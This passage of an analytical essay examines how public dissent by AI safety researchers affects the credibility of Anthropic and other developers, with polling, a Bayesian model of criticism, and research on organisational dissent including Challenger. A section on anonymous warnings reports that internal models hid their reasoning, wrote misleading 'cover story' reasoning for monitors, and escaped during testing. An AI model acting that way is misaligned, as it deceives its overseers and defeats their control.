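Coxon and Hubinger could have caused little of what was in the September essay, because most of it was not new. Amodei had proposed outside testing and government power over releases three months earlier, and he had signed the July letter on pacing. Before Coxon resigned, Anthropic had also said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to Huamani. The embedded evaluators had a precedent too, as the evaluation nonprofit METR had been reviewing the company's risk reports for a year.

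The resignation may have had a small effect on the timing of Amodei's essay. The essay links to one Jakub Pachocki published on 6 September, so Amodei was still working on it that week. He could have finished it sooner than he intended because Anthropic was in the news.

The November measures are harder to explain without dissent. Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. He said no security incident, or credible fear of one, prompted the decision. The Hugging Face breach explains OpenAI's first shutdown much better than dissent does. If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic's delay had no such trigger, and its alignment researchers are the people most likely to have argued for more time to work on alignment. Hubinger is the obvious candidate, but neither he nor Amodei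 is known to have said that he argued for the delay.

Nearly half of the July letter's first signers worked at Anthropic, including its chief executive. A researcher there who asks for a slower pace may therefore be repeating what the founders say informally, rather than trying to persuade them. Coxon's resignation was clearly a protest, but Hubinger's post may have been either a protest or an honest answer from someone who expected his employer to tolerate it.

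### What Anthropic has carried out

Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators within five weeks. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also using the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

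The METR team's first test was to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions covered confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

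That is a respectable reason, because a detailed account of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up research would help anyone trying to do the same, which would work against pacing. METR also had the right to say when redactions affected its findings, and it did so. But readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust, and another expert might have interpreted the hidden evidence differently, since METR wrote that much of it could be read in several ways.

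The blogger SE Gyges had argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), that METR could not do the job. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The rules for accountants would probably disqualify people with such ties. Gyges also objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

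The most serious of these objections is that METR lacks authority. METR can replace a reviewer who is too friendly with Anthropic, and the company says that its evaluators should hold no equity in it. But a bank supervisor works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, while METR can only report what it finds, with redactions. Amodei's own proposals imply this weakness, since he wants the law to require evaluators. Until it does, the arrangement provides good information but does little to restrain Anthropic.

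The other measures are more recent. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that the company has paused general releases of new advanced models until safety and security measures catch up. Outsiders can check this easily because they would notice a release, but they can't check the training delay the same way. The delay was apparently still under way on 30 November, when ABC News published *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Nobody outside the company can yet say whether Anthropic will observe the 14-day wait.

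Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the shorter of the two periods that Amodei thinks alignment research could use is about nine times as long. Chips can also stay in use when one model is delayed. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, most of the computing power moved to other models.

The steps that depend on others have gone more slowly. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The White House has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei mentions approvingly. Neither the accord nor the hotline limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

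Anthropic announced the delay and the pause on releases less than two weeks after its shares began trading. New shareholders may be less patient with the cost of these decisions than private backers were. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors can legally weigh a public purpose against profit, which gives them some protection if they choose to wait. Amodei says the company will postpone training further if necessary. A second delay would be more convincing than the first because investors would have had time to object by then.

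### The anonymous warnings

On 24 November, six days before the second essay, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that these models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that staff had found them difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover story" versions of it for the people monitoring them.

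This testimony is anonymous, so readers can't tell how many of the sources worked at Anthropic, what jobs they held or whether they had seen the tests themselves. "Many employees" could mean a majority of the safety staff or a few dozen people out of thousands. Still, more than two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and public evidence supports one part of it. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the company certainly had a stronger model than the ones it had released.

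The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. That accusation is sharper than anything Hubinger or Marks said under their own names, and it is hard to reconcile with Marks's claim about seniority. The critics may have worked at OpenAI, or people may be blunter when they are anonymous.

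OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson also mentioned the delay to pretraining, so Anthropic had decided on the delay before the report appeared.

Neither company denied that its staff were worried, and Anthropic made a good point about internal models. A model that never reaches customers can still escape during testing, as several did that summer. It can also keep helping to design its successor, while fewer outsiders can see how it behaves. The pause on general releases, which will last at least six weeks, therefore addresses only part of what the sources feared and falls short of the end to training that some wanted.

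## Does open disagreement make a company more or less credible?

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science had said that the company had no plan for superintelligence, and its chief executive had said that AI could be built safely. An outsider who heard both might reasonably conclude that Anthropic was honest but unprepared. So a company can become more credible about danger while people lose confidence in its safety work. The public, lawmakers and investors also cared about different things.

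### Why one warning got 100 million views

Jan Leike's resignation post in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours. Jacob Coxon's passed 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, says his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but the number of people was probably smaller, since one person can view a post several times.

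Seniority doesn't explain these numbers. Leike had jointly led OpenAI's work on superintelligence, while Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and better-known people had already made his argument. But Coxon had unusual support from colleagues still at Anthropic, including Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and the safety researcher Joe Benton, who called his account "broadly accurate". His post also came after a summer in which AI models had broken into other companies' systems.

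Lichtenberg puts more weight on the backlash against data centres. Polls showed Americans turning against them in February and March 2026. By the time Coxon posted, 64 percent of respondents in one survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. People who already resented the industry may have been more willing to share a warning about it. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly timing, and a lucky early share from a popular account could also explain much of the difference.

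The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe a process they call an availability cascade. People judge a danger partly by how easily it comes to mind. When someone describes a danger vividly, others repeat the description, which makes the danger easier to recall and seem more plausible, so more people repeat it, even without new evidence. In a related process, an information cascade, each person sees that many others already believe something and sensibly gives the others' judgement more weight than their own. But if most of those others were also copying, the group knows much less than its size suggests.

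As Lichtenberg points out, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon's reach therefore doesn't count against him, but it doesn't make him more believable than Sharma either. An outsider judging the danger should ignore the view count and look at what Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Benton each knew. Their four opinions are weaker evidence than four independent ones, because they worked at the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments.

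### Did the public trust the companies less afterwards?

Public trust was already low. In a survey Anthropic published before Coxon resigned, only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Semafor reported on polling by Bentley University and Gallup in which 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) describes an August survey of Americans aged 18 to 34 in which more than three in four did not trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and about 70 percent distrusted Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg.

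Amodei had warned about AI more insistently than Zuckerberg, and young people evidently did not reward him for it. But a gap of a few points is weak evidence when many respondents may barely know the executives.

Two pollsters asked the same question before and after Coxon's post. In March, 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives (Bloomberg, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). The figure was 53 percent in Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. Lange's *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026) provides the other comparison, reporting a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September.

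| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? | 55% yes (March) | 53% yes (late September) |
| Is AI having a negative effect on society? | 36% yes (August) | 39% yes (20 September) |
| Do you trust AI companies, or businesses using AI? | 15% to 27%, depending on the question | 24% trust AI companies' leaders at least somewhat |

Neither of the repeated questions shows a clear change. The rise from 36 to 39 percent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll could be chance, because the poll has a margin of error of 3 points and the difference between two polls of that size has a margin of about 4. The figures on trust come from differently worded questions, so they can't show a trend. The most one can say is that the warnings did not cause trust to collapse, perhaps because it was already low.

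In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, about two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and only 26 percent thought AI leaders were giving such warnings as a marketing stunt (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Yet in the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in those leaders. If the two polls describe the same public, at least 48 percent of Americans distrust the leaders but don't dismiss their warnings as marketing.

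These views are consistent. People discount self-serving claims from someone they distrust, but they may believe that person's embarrassing admissions. A company that warns about its own products may therefore persuade the public that the products are dangerous, but not that the company should be in charge of them. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

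More than one poll shows a wish for outside control. Lange reports that 73 percent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and that 55 percent thought slowing development would be good, while 13 percent thought it would be bad. In October, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, and few had much confidence in either party to manage it, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). British opinion of AI companies is also unfavourable, though YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found tobacco and gambling companies far more unpopular.

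September was also a poor test of how disagreement affects credibility. Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei and Altman all said that AI was dangerous and that companies should slow down, and 69 percent of Lange's respondents had followed the news about the companies' calls for a slowdown. Most people therefore heard insiders agreeing about the danger, and the argument over whether Anthropic had gone on too long was harder to notice.

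Experiments on other subjects give some idea of how visible disagreement affects people's beliefs. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), Sander van der Linden and colleagues surveyed 1,104 Americans and told some of them that 97 percent of climate scientists agreed that people were causing climate change. Those people raised their estimates of scientific agreement by about 13 percentage points, but their own beliefs about climate change moved much less. If agreement affects beliefs about AI in the same way, seeing Yann LeCun contradict Geoffrey Hinton should make people somewhat less sure that AI is dangerous.

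Admitting uncertainty seems to do little harm to a speaker's credibility. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments with 5,780 people. Giving a range around a statistic reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly. But a statistician who gives a range isn't contradicting an employer. To measure how Hubinger's post affected trust in Anthropic, a researcher would have to show people Amodei's statements, at random either alone or next to Hubinger's, and then ask how much they trust the company.

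### What politicians did with the warnings

Once researchers speak publicly, neither they nor their employer can control which policies others use their words to support. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, used Coxon's post to support a much stronger measure than Anthropic wanted. Huamani reports that Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, arguing that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger. Amodei rejects a pause.

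Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who had championed the failed ban on state AI laws in 2025, called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg considers this response faster and more bipartisan than the one to any earlier resignation.

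Cruz's remark did not commit him to anything, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November. Lange saw little chance of quick federal action, partly because President Trump favoured fast AI development.

*AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Trump, the Chinese authorities and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the concerns fearmongering. Huang, who called the worries "made up", sells chips that companies would have less reason to buy in a slowdown. Trump wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. These motives don't show that either man was wrong about the danger, but both would need better evidence than their own opinion to persuade a sceptical legislator.

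An eminent scientist who disagrees with warnings about AI can help politicians justify rejecting them. LeCun opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and Hinton supported it, so legislators on either side could cite a Turing Award winner. Such disagreement probably favours existing law, because a politician who is unsure can postpone a new law more comfortably than pass one.

A legislator could instead rely on people outside the companies. According to ABC7 San Francisco, more than 100 outside experts advised on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which finds that today's systems have begun to show some of the abilities that might let them cause a catastrophe, though not yet at the level required. The report is less dramatic than a resignation, but a legislator can use it without guessing why one employee spoke.

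Demonstrated capabilities seem to have influenced the federal government more than dissent did, since officials had begun to act before Coxon resigned. Earlier in the summer, the government had twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, because officials feared cyberattacks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that officials who publicly favoured deregulation privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach would not work.

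### What investors noticed

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares in September 2026, so no share price could directly show what investors thought of Coxon's post. Two days after the post, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) called the prospect of an apocalypse "surprisingly bullish", meaning that it encouraged investors to expect gains.

A system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably also be able to earn a great deal of money. If it killed everyone, an investor who had moved money from Anthropic to another company would be no better off. Share prices therefore mostly reflect the futures in which people survive, and even a 10 percent chance of extinction may hardly affect prices.

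A slowdown is different, because it reduces profits in futures where investors survive. On Monday 14 September, after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed slower development, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 1 percent, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). The timing and direction of the fall are consistent with investors expecting a slowdown to reduce profits, but the index often moves that much in a day for other reasons.

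Google's shares had fallen further in August, on the day Jeff Dean's departure became known. These episodes suggest that investors care much more about a scientist leaving or a company possibly slowing down than about a scientist saying the technology could be fatal. Anthropic went ahead with its share offering in November. It might have raised more without Hubinger's remark about the missing plan, but the remark did not scare investors away.

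Outsiders should consider investors' reactions when they interpret the companies' warnings. If investors don't mind hearing about extinction, an executive who talks about it gives up less than the public may think. Proposing to slow down is a bigger sacrifice.

### Admission, advertisement or bid for rules?

The simplest explanation for a warning from inside a company is that the speaker believes it and is willing to give something up to say so. Coxon fits this well, since he gave up his unvested shares and left the industry. Hubinger kept his job, so he may have lost nothing, but he took a risk by telling the public that his employer was not clearly on track.

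Sceptics think talk of catastrophe helps companies make their products look all-powerful. Huamani reports that Coxon denied his fears were a "marketing stunt", but someone taking part in one would deny it too. What he said about the risks is better evidence, because a company trying to impress customers might say that its model is astonishingly capable, but it has no obvious reason to add that its staff are gambling with people's lives or that it doesn't know how to control what comes next.

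The executives' warnings are harder to separate from advertising. Amodei wrote in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to ABC7 San Francisco. That warning is also a remarkable claim about what his industry will soon be able to build. But he and Altman signed a statement in 2023 comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, so they did not invent their fears for a share sale in 2026, although they were already raising money and selling AI then.

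The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, decades before companies sold chatbots. This is a reason to judge the argument about AI risk separately from the people now making it.

On the third reading, companies warn of danger because they want rules that their rivals will struggle to meet. LeCun made this accusation in 2025 in defence of open-source models. The accusation became easier to make in the summer of 2026, when the heads of the three leading companies all published proposals for regulation. In Axios' comparison, they want different things:

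- Amodei wants a federal agency that could block a model's release from the start.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a standards body that the industry funds and the federal government oversees. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could become a condition of selling in the market.
- Altman wants an American-led international forum to certify countries and companies, with access to frontier models and markets as the reward for complying.

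All three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require, while a start-up might have none. Critics therefore fear regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public end up protecting the largest companies. But the proposals would cover only the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so most start-ups would be exempt. They would still cover a company that wanted to release a frontier model's weights, which may be why Martindale found supporters of open weights much less keen.

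This reading explains Coxon and Hubinger poorly. Sanders's proposed pause, the measure that drew most directly on Coxon's warning, would have stopped Anthropic along with its competitors. An executive seeking favourable rules would hardly want a departing employee to accuse the company of irresponsibility two months before a share sale.

These readings can also all be true at once. A chief executive might fear AI, enjoy the attention that the fear brings, and prefer a law that suits the company. In that case, asking whether the executive would have given a different warning if the danger were smaller is more useful than asking which motive is the "real" one.

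Some evidence would help show whether executives' fears are sincere or mainly a way to hinder competitors. If the fears are sincere, executives should also express them in private messages, which investigators or a lawsuit might one day make public. A company that mainly wanted to hinder competitors should lose interest in a safety law once amendments exempt smaller rivals and bind only the largest developers. Amodei's power to block releases could be a useful test, because Anthropic would be among the first companies affected.

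A company's public statements about AI risk can also be compared with its prospectus, the document that describes its shares to buyers. American law makes a company liable if its prospectus misstates or leaves out something important. A company that stressed extinction to legislators but treated it as remote in its prospectus would look insincere to one audience or the other. A prospectus that does warn about losing control of AI is weaker evidence of sincerity, because lawyers put almost every imaginable risk into such documents. A disclosure that the company's own safety leads thought it was unprepared would be much stronger evidence.

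If executives' warnings about catastrophe are marketing, they should also become rarer when they stop working. Suppose investors began to value companies less when their executives gave such warnings. Executives who kept giving them would be easier to believe, while a sudden turn to optimism would support the sceptics.

### What criticism and silence are worth

How much a warning should change an outsider's mind depends on what the outsider already believed and how much more likely the warning is if the company's safety work is inadequate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the work is inadequate. If it is, there is a 50 percent chance that the head of safety would criticise it publicly. If the work is adequate, the chance is 20 percent, because a demanding scientist may complain about a company that is doing well enough.

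In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such companies, safety work is inadequate at 200 and adequate at 800. Safety leads publicly criticize their company at 100 of the first group and 160 of the second. Safety work is therefore inadequate at 100 of the 260 companies whose safety leads speak out, or about 38 percent, compared with 100 of the 740 whose safety leads stay silent, or about 14 percent.

Suppose every company adopts contracts that cut both probabilities of criticism to a tenth of their previous values. Then only 26 safety leads speak out, 10 of them at inadequate companies. Of the 974 companies whose safety leads stay silent, 190 are inadequate.

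| Illustrative figures | Staff free to criticise | Contracts discourage criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of criticism if safety work is inadequate | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of criticism if it is adequate | 20% | 2% |
| Estimate that it is inadequate, after criticism | 38% | 38% |
| The same estimate, after silence | 14% | 19.5% |

With the contracts in place, silence barely lowers the outsider's estimate of the chance that the company is inadequate, from 20 percent to 19.5 percent. Criticism still raises that estimate to 38 percent, because criticism remains two and a half times as likely at an inadequate company as at an adequate one.

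Restrictive contracts might make the rare criticism more alarming, since people with minor complaints would be the first to stay quiet. If the contracts reduced the probability of public criticism to 10 percent at inadequate companies and 1 percent at adequate ones, criticism would raise the estimated probability that a company is inadequate to about 71 percent. This may be one reason to take seriously a person who gives up shares to speak.

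A second criticism adds evidence only to the extent that it is independent of the first. If another safety lead at the same company judged the matter independently, with the same probabilities, their criticism would raise the outsider's estimate from 38 percent to about 61 percent. If they only repeated the first critic, the estimate should stay at 38 percent. It should also stay there if 100 million people see and share a post. If the sceptics were right that warnings are marketing, safety leads would issue them just as often at adequate companies as at inadequate ones, and even the first warning should leave the estimate at 20 percent.

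In this example, an inadequate company gains from discouraging criticism, because the average estimate it faces falls from about 26 percent with free speech to 20.5 percent with the contracts. An adequate company does slightly better with free speech, at about 18.5 percent against 19.9. An inadequate company therefore has a much stronger reason to stop its staff from speaking than an adequate one has to let them speak.

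In practice, outsiders don't know how likely a safety lead is to speak out, and would have to guess from contracts, past dismissals and how often staff have spoken before. Even a rough guess helps in comparing companies. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement terms against people who raise safety concerns, so criticism from its safety leads should worry outsiders somewhat, and their silence should be somewhat reassuring. Some of Google's British contracts still ban disparagement for life, so silence from the researchers who signed them is much weaker evidence that they are satisfied.

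## What does research on dissent in other organisations show?

Criticism from inside a company gives outsiders some evidence about its safety work. The company's managers can use the criticism more directly, because a colleague who disagrees may know something they don't. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether groups whose members disagree make better decisions, and some public institutions have written rules for handling people who object.

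### Why groups miss what their members know

Psychologists call it a hidden profile when each member of a group knows something the others don't, and the best choice becomes clear only when they put everything together. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus found that 83 percent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18 percent did when the facts were scattered. Groups that started out divided found the answer 12 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for groups that started out agreeing, although Stasser and Titus had expected initial disagreement to help.

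Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested the idea again with better controls in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006). They asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C was the best, with seven strengths and three weaknesses, while the others each had four strengths and six weaknesses.

No student could see this alone. Each student's sheet listed all four of A's strengths but only two of A's six weaknesses, and each student saw a different two. B and D also appeared to have four strengths and two weaknesses. For C, each sheet listed all three weaknesses but only three of the seven strengths. Subtracting weaknesses from strengths on any one sheet gives A a score of plus two and C a score of zero. With all the facts, A scores minus two and C scores plus four.

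The researchers asked the students for their preferences and then put them into groups that agreed or disagreed. They analysed 135 groups:

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one of them preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

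Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 percent of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 percent for groups that agreed. The members of one group that agreed named their favourite and chose it without mentioning any facts. Having one dissenter helped a group about as much as a three-way split did.

The 26 percent is close to chance, since a group that picked one of the four names at random would be right 25 percent of the time. Disagreement among people who were all wrong therefore only brought groups back to the level of chance. The 62 percent is better evidence that disagreement helps, because a group that adopted one member's choice at random would have been right only a third of the time. But giving everyone the facts in advance worked best. An executive who has read the safety team's test results may have less need for a dissenter to bring them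 up.

The researchers also told the students that one candidate was clearly the best. Nobody can promise an AI company that one of its options is right, and the company may never learn whether a cautious decision was necessary. Disagreement helped the students mainly by bringing out facts, so it may help less when people have the same facts but weigh them differently. Mark Zuckerberg and Shengjia Zhao, for instance, both expect superintelligence soon but disagree about how to prepare for it.

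### Sincere critics and assigned ones

A company can appoint a devil's advocate to disagree. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether this works as well as sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. A third person either agreed, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had scripted all the arguments, and the sincere critic and the devil's advocate used identical words.

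An early study by Nemeth and her colleagues suggested that a devil's advocate mostly prompted people to find more support for what they already believed. In 2001 they compared a sincere minority with three kinds of devil's advocate. One argued for a view the others knew the advocate held, another argued against the advocate's known view, and the third kept their real view hidden. People exposed to the sincere minority produced more and better solutions than those exposed to any of the three advocates. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that someone who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking, but nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending.

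Role-played dissent is still better than none. *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) cites a review of earlier experiments in which people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. A company's safety team falls somewhere between role-played and sincere dissent, because the company pays its members to look for problems, but they may well believe what they say, as Evan Hubinger evidently does.

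A sincere critic may also need a share in the decision. In 2001 Carsten De Dreu and Michael West reported from surveys of working teams that those with more minority dissent were more innovative, but only if members took part in decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues criticise such surveys for relying on people's memories of how much their team disagreed. People who know that a project went well may remember the arguments as useful. The finding is also about innovation rather than safety. Still, it fits the experience of Alex Turner, who could send Google's managers a 25-page proposal but had no part in deciding on the Pentagon contract.

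### When arguments do harm

Studies of real teams are much less encouraging than the experiments. Researchers usually ask team members how often they disagree about the work (task conflict) and compare the answers with the team's performance. The correlation can range from −1, meaning that performance falls perfectly in line with rising task conflict, to 1, meaning that the two rise together perfectly.

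De Dreu and Weingart combined 26 such results and found a correlation of −0.20, although management textbooks of the time taught that task conflict was useful. De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012) reviewed many more studies in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* and found almost no relationship on average. The latest of these reviews, Yuan, Yin and Sun's *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, found a correlation of −0.09 across 211 samples of teams.

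That relationship is very weak and would account for less than 1 percent of the differences in performance between teams. It also varied a great deal between settings. If the true correlations follow a bell curve with the spread that Yuan and colleagues estimate, task conflict goes with better performance in a little over a third of settings. Personal friction was more consistently harmful, with a correlation of −0.28. Struggles over rank had the most negative correlation, −0.38, though only 15 samples measured them.

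These figures can't show that arguments cause poor performance, because a failing team has more to argue about. The relationship between conflict and performance was more negative when team members rated their own performance, and more positive when the survey asked about debates instead of conflicts. Experimenters who put people with different opinions in a room are studying milder disagreement than that found in teams whose members report a lot of conflict.

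The reviews give some reason to think that disagreement does less harm to decisions about releasing a model than to other work. Both newer reviews found that task conflict harmed the quality of decisions less than a team's general effectiveness. De Wit and colleagues also found it less harmful in top management teams than in other teams, but Yuan and colleagues, with more data, found no clear difference.

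Task conflict did the most harm in samples where it tended to occur together with personal friction. Yann LeCun's last year at Meta may be an example. His argument about language models became mixed up with his resentment of his new manager, and his colleagues may have found it hard to separate the two. Lindred Greer, one of the researchers behind the 2012 review, told MacBride (2015) that teams need a critic who is "constructive and careful in communication". Jacob Coxon's post accusing colleagues of gambling with people's lives is hard to reconcile with that advice, though by then he was addressing the public and no longer trying to persuade his team.

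### The night before the Challenger launch

Careful engineers can also lose an argument. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the argument on the evening before the launch between NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters.

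The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C) and hot gas had leaked past some of the primary seals. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had seen that the grease behind those seals was "jet black". He argued that cold rubber would be too hard to seal the joint quickly, and that it would be like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F.

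Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, disputed this. George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful ones. Their point about the data was reasonable, since gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, and Boisjoly admitted he could not quantify his concern.

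Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw they weren't getting through. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA to launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

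The engineers' objection blocked the launch for about two hours because Hardy would not overrule Thiokol. But the power to block it belonged to the company, so Thiokol's managers could drop the objection without the engineers' consent. Lund had both technical authority and a manager's job, somewhat like Alexandr Wang at Meta, and he changed his answer when his boss asked him to think as a manager.

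Lund later said that NASA usually made Thiokol prove that its boosters were ready to fly. That night the engineers were instead trying to prove that the seals would fail, which they couldn't do. Under OpenAI's monitoring rules of August 2026, the people who want to continue must show that an alarm is false.

The objections also never reached the people in charge of the launch. Late that night Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Four senior officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, told the commission they had not known that Thiokol had objected. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known, although that was easier to say after the accident.

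The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position against their engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised Marshall's managers for trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of reporting them to their superiors. NASA had restricted further launches after finding damage to a seal in 1985, but Mulloy waived the restriction for six flights in a row without Aldrich's knowledge. The commission also found that NASA had not accepted its own engineers' judgement that the joint's design was unacceptable. So by the night of the conference call, people had been overruling or playing down warnings about this joint for years.

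Challenger is famous because the engineers were right. Commissions don't investigate when managers overrule an engineer and the flight goes well, so the case can't show how often such objections are correct. It does show that letting people speak is not enough. Hardy testified that nobody on the call was stopped from expressing a view, and the commission's account gives little reason to doubt him.

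### Making an institution answer

Some institutions have tried to give objections more weight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear power plants, lets staff file a "differing professional opinion" against an established agency position. The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for diplomats who disagree with foreign policy. At the Federal Reserve, members of the committee that sets interest rates can vote against the majority, and the committee publishes each member's vote.

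| | NRC opinions | Dissent Channel | Federal Reserve votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may object | Employees and contractors | American staff of the department | The committee's voting members, normally 12 |
| Who must reply | A senior manager, after a panel's review; the objector can appeal | The department's policy planning staff | Nobody |
| What the public sees | Some case files | Nothing, unless someone leaks it | Names and brief reasons the same day, a full transcript after about five years |

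The NRC's procedure covers the widest range of disagreements. According to an NRC poster, staff can object on technical, legal or policy issues, and can use a separate "non-concurrence" process while a document is still in draft. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin’ at the NRC* reports that staff who are unhappy with the written reply to a non-concurrence can then file a differing professional opinion. Objectors don't need to allege that anyone broke a rule. The NRC (2015) describes the programme as for the "conscientious expression of a judgment" that differs from an established view.

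Requiring managers to answer dissent takes time. The NRC's *DPO-2008-001* (2010), for example, covers a 2008 case about how the agency was closing a long-running safety issue with reactor cooling. Senior managers were still exchanging memos about the appeal in July 2009, and the agency released the file in June 2010. An AI company may train and release several models in that time.

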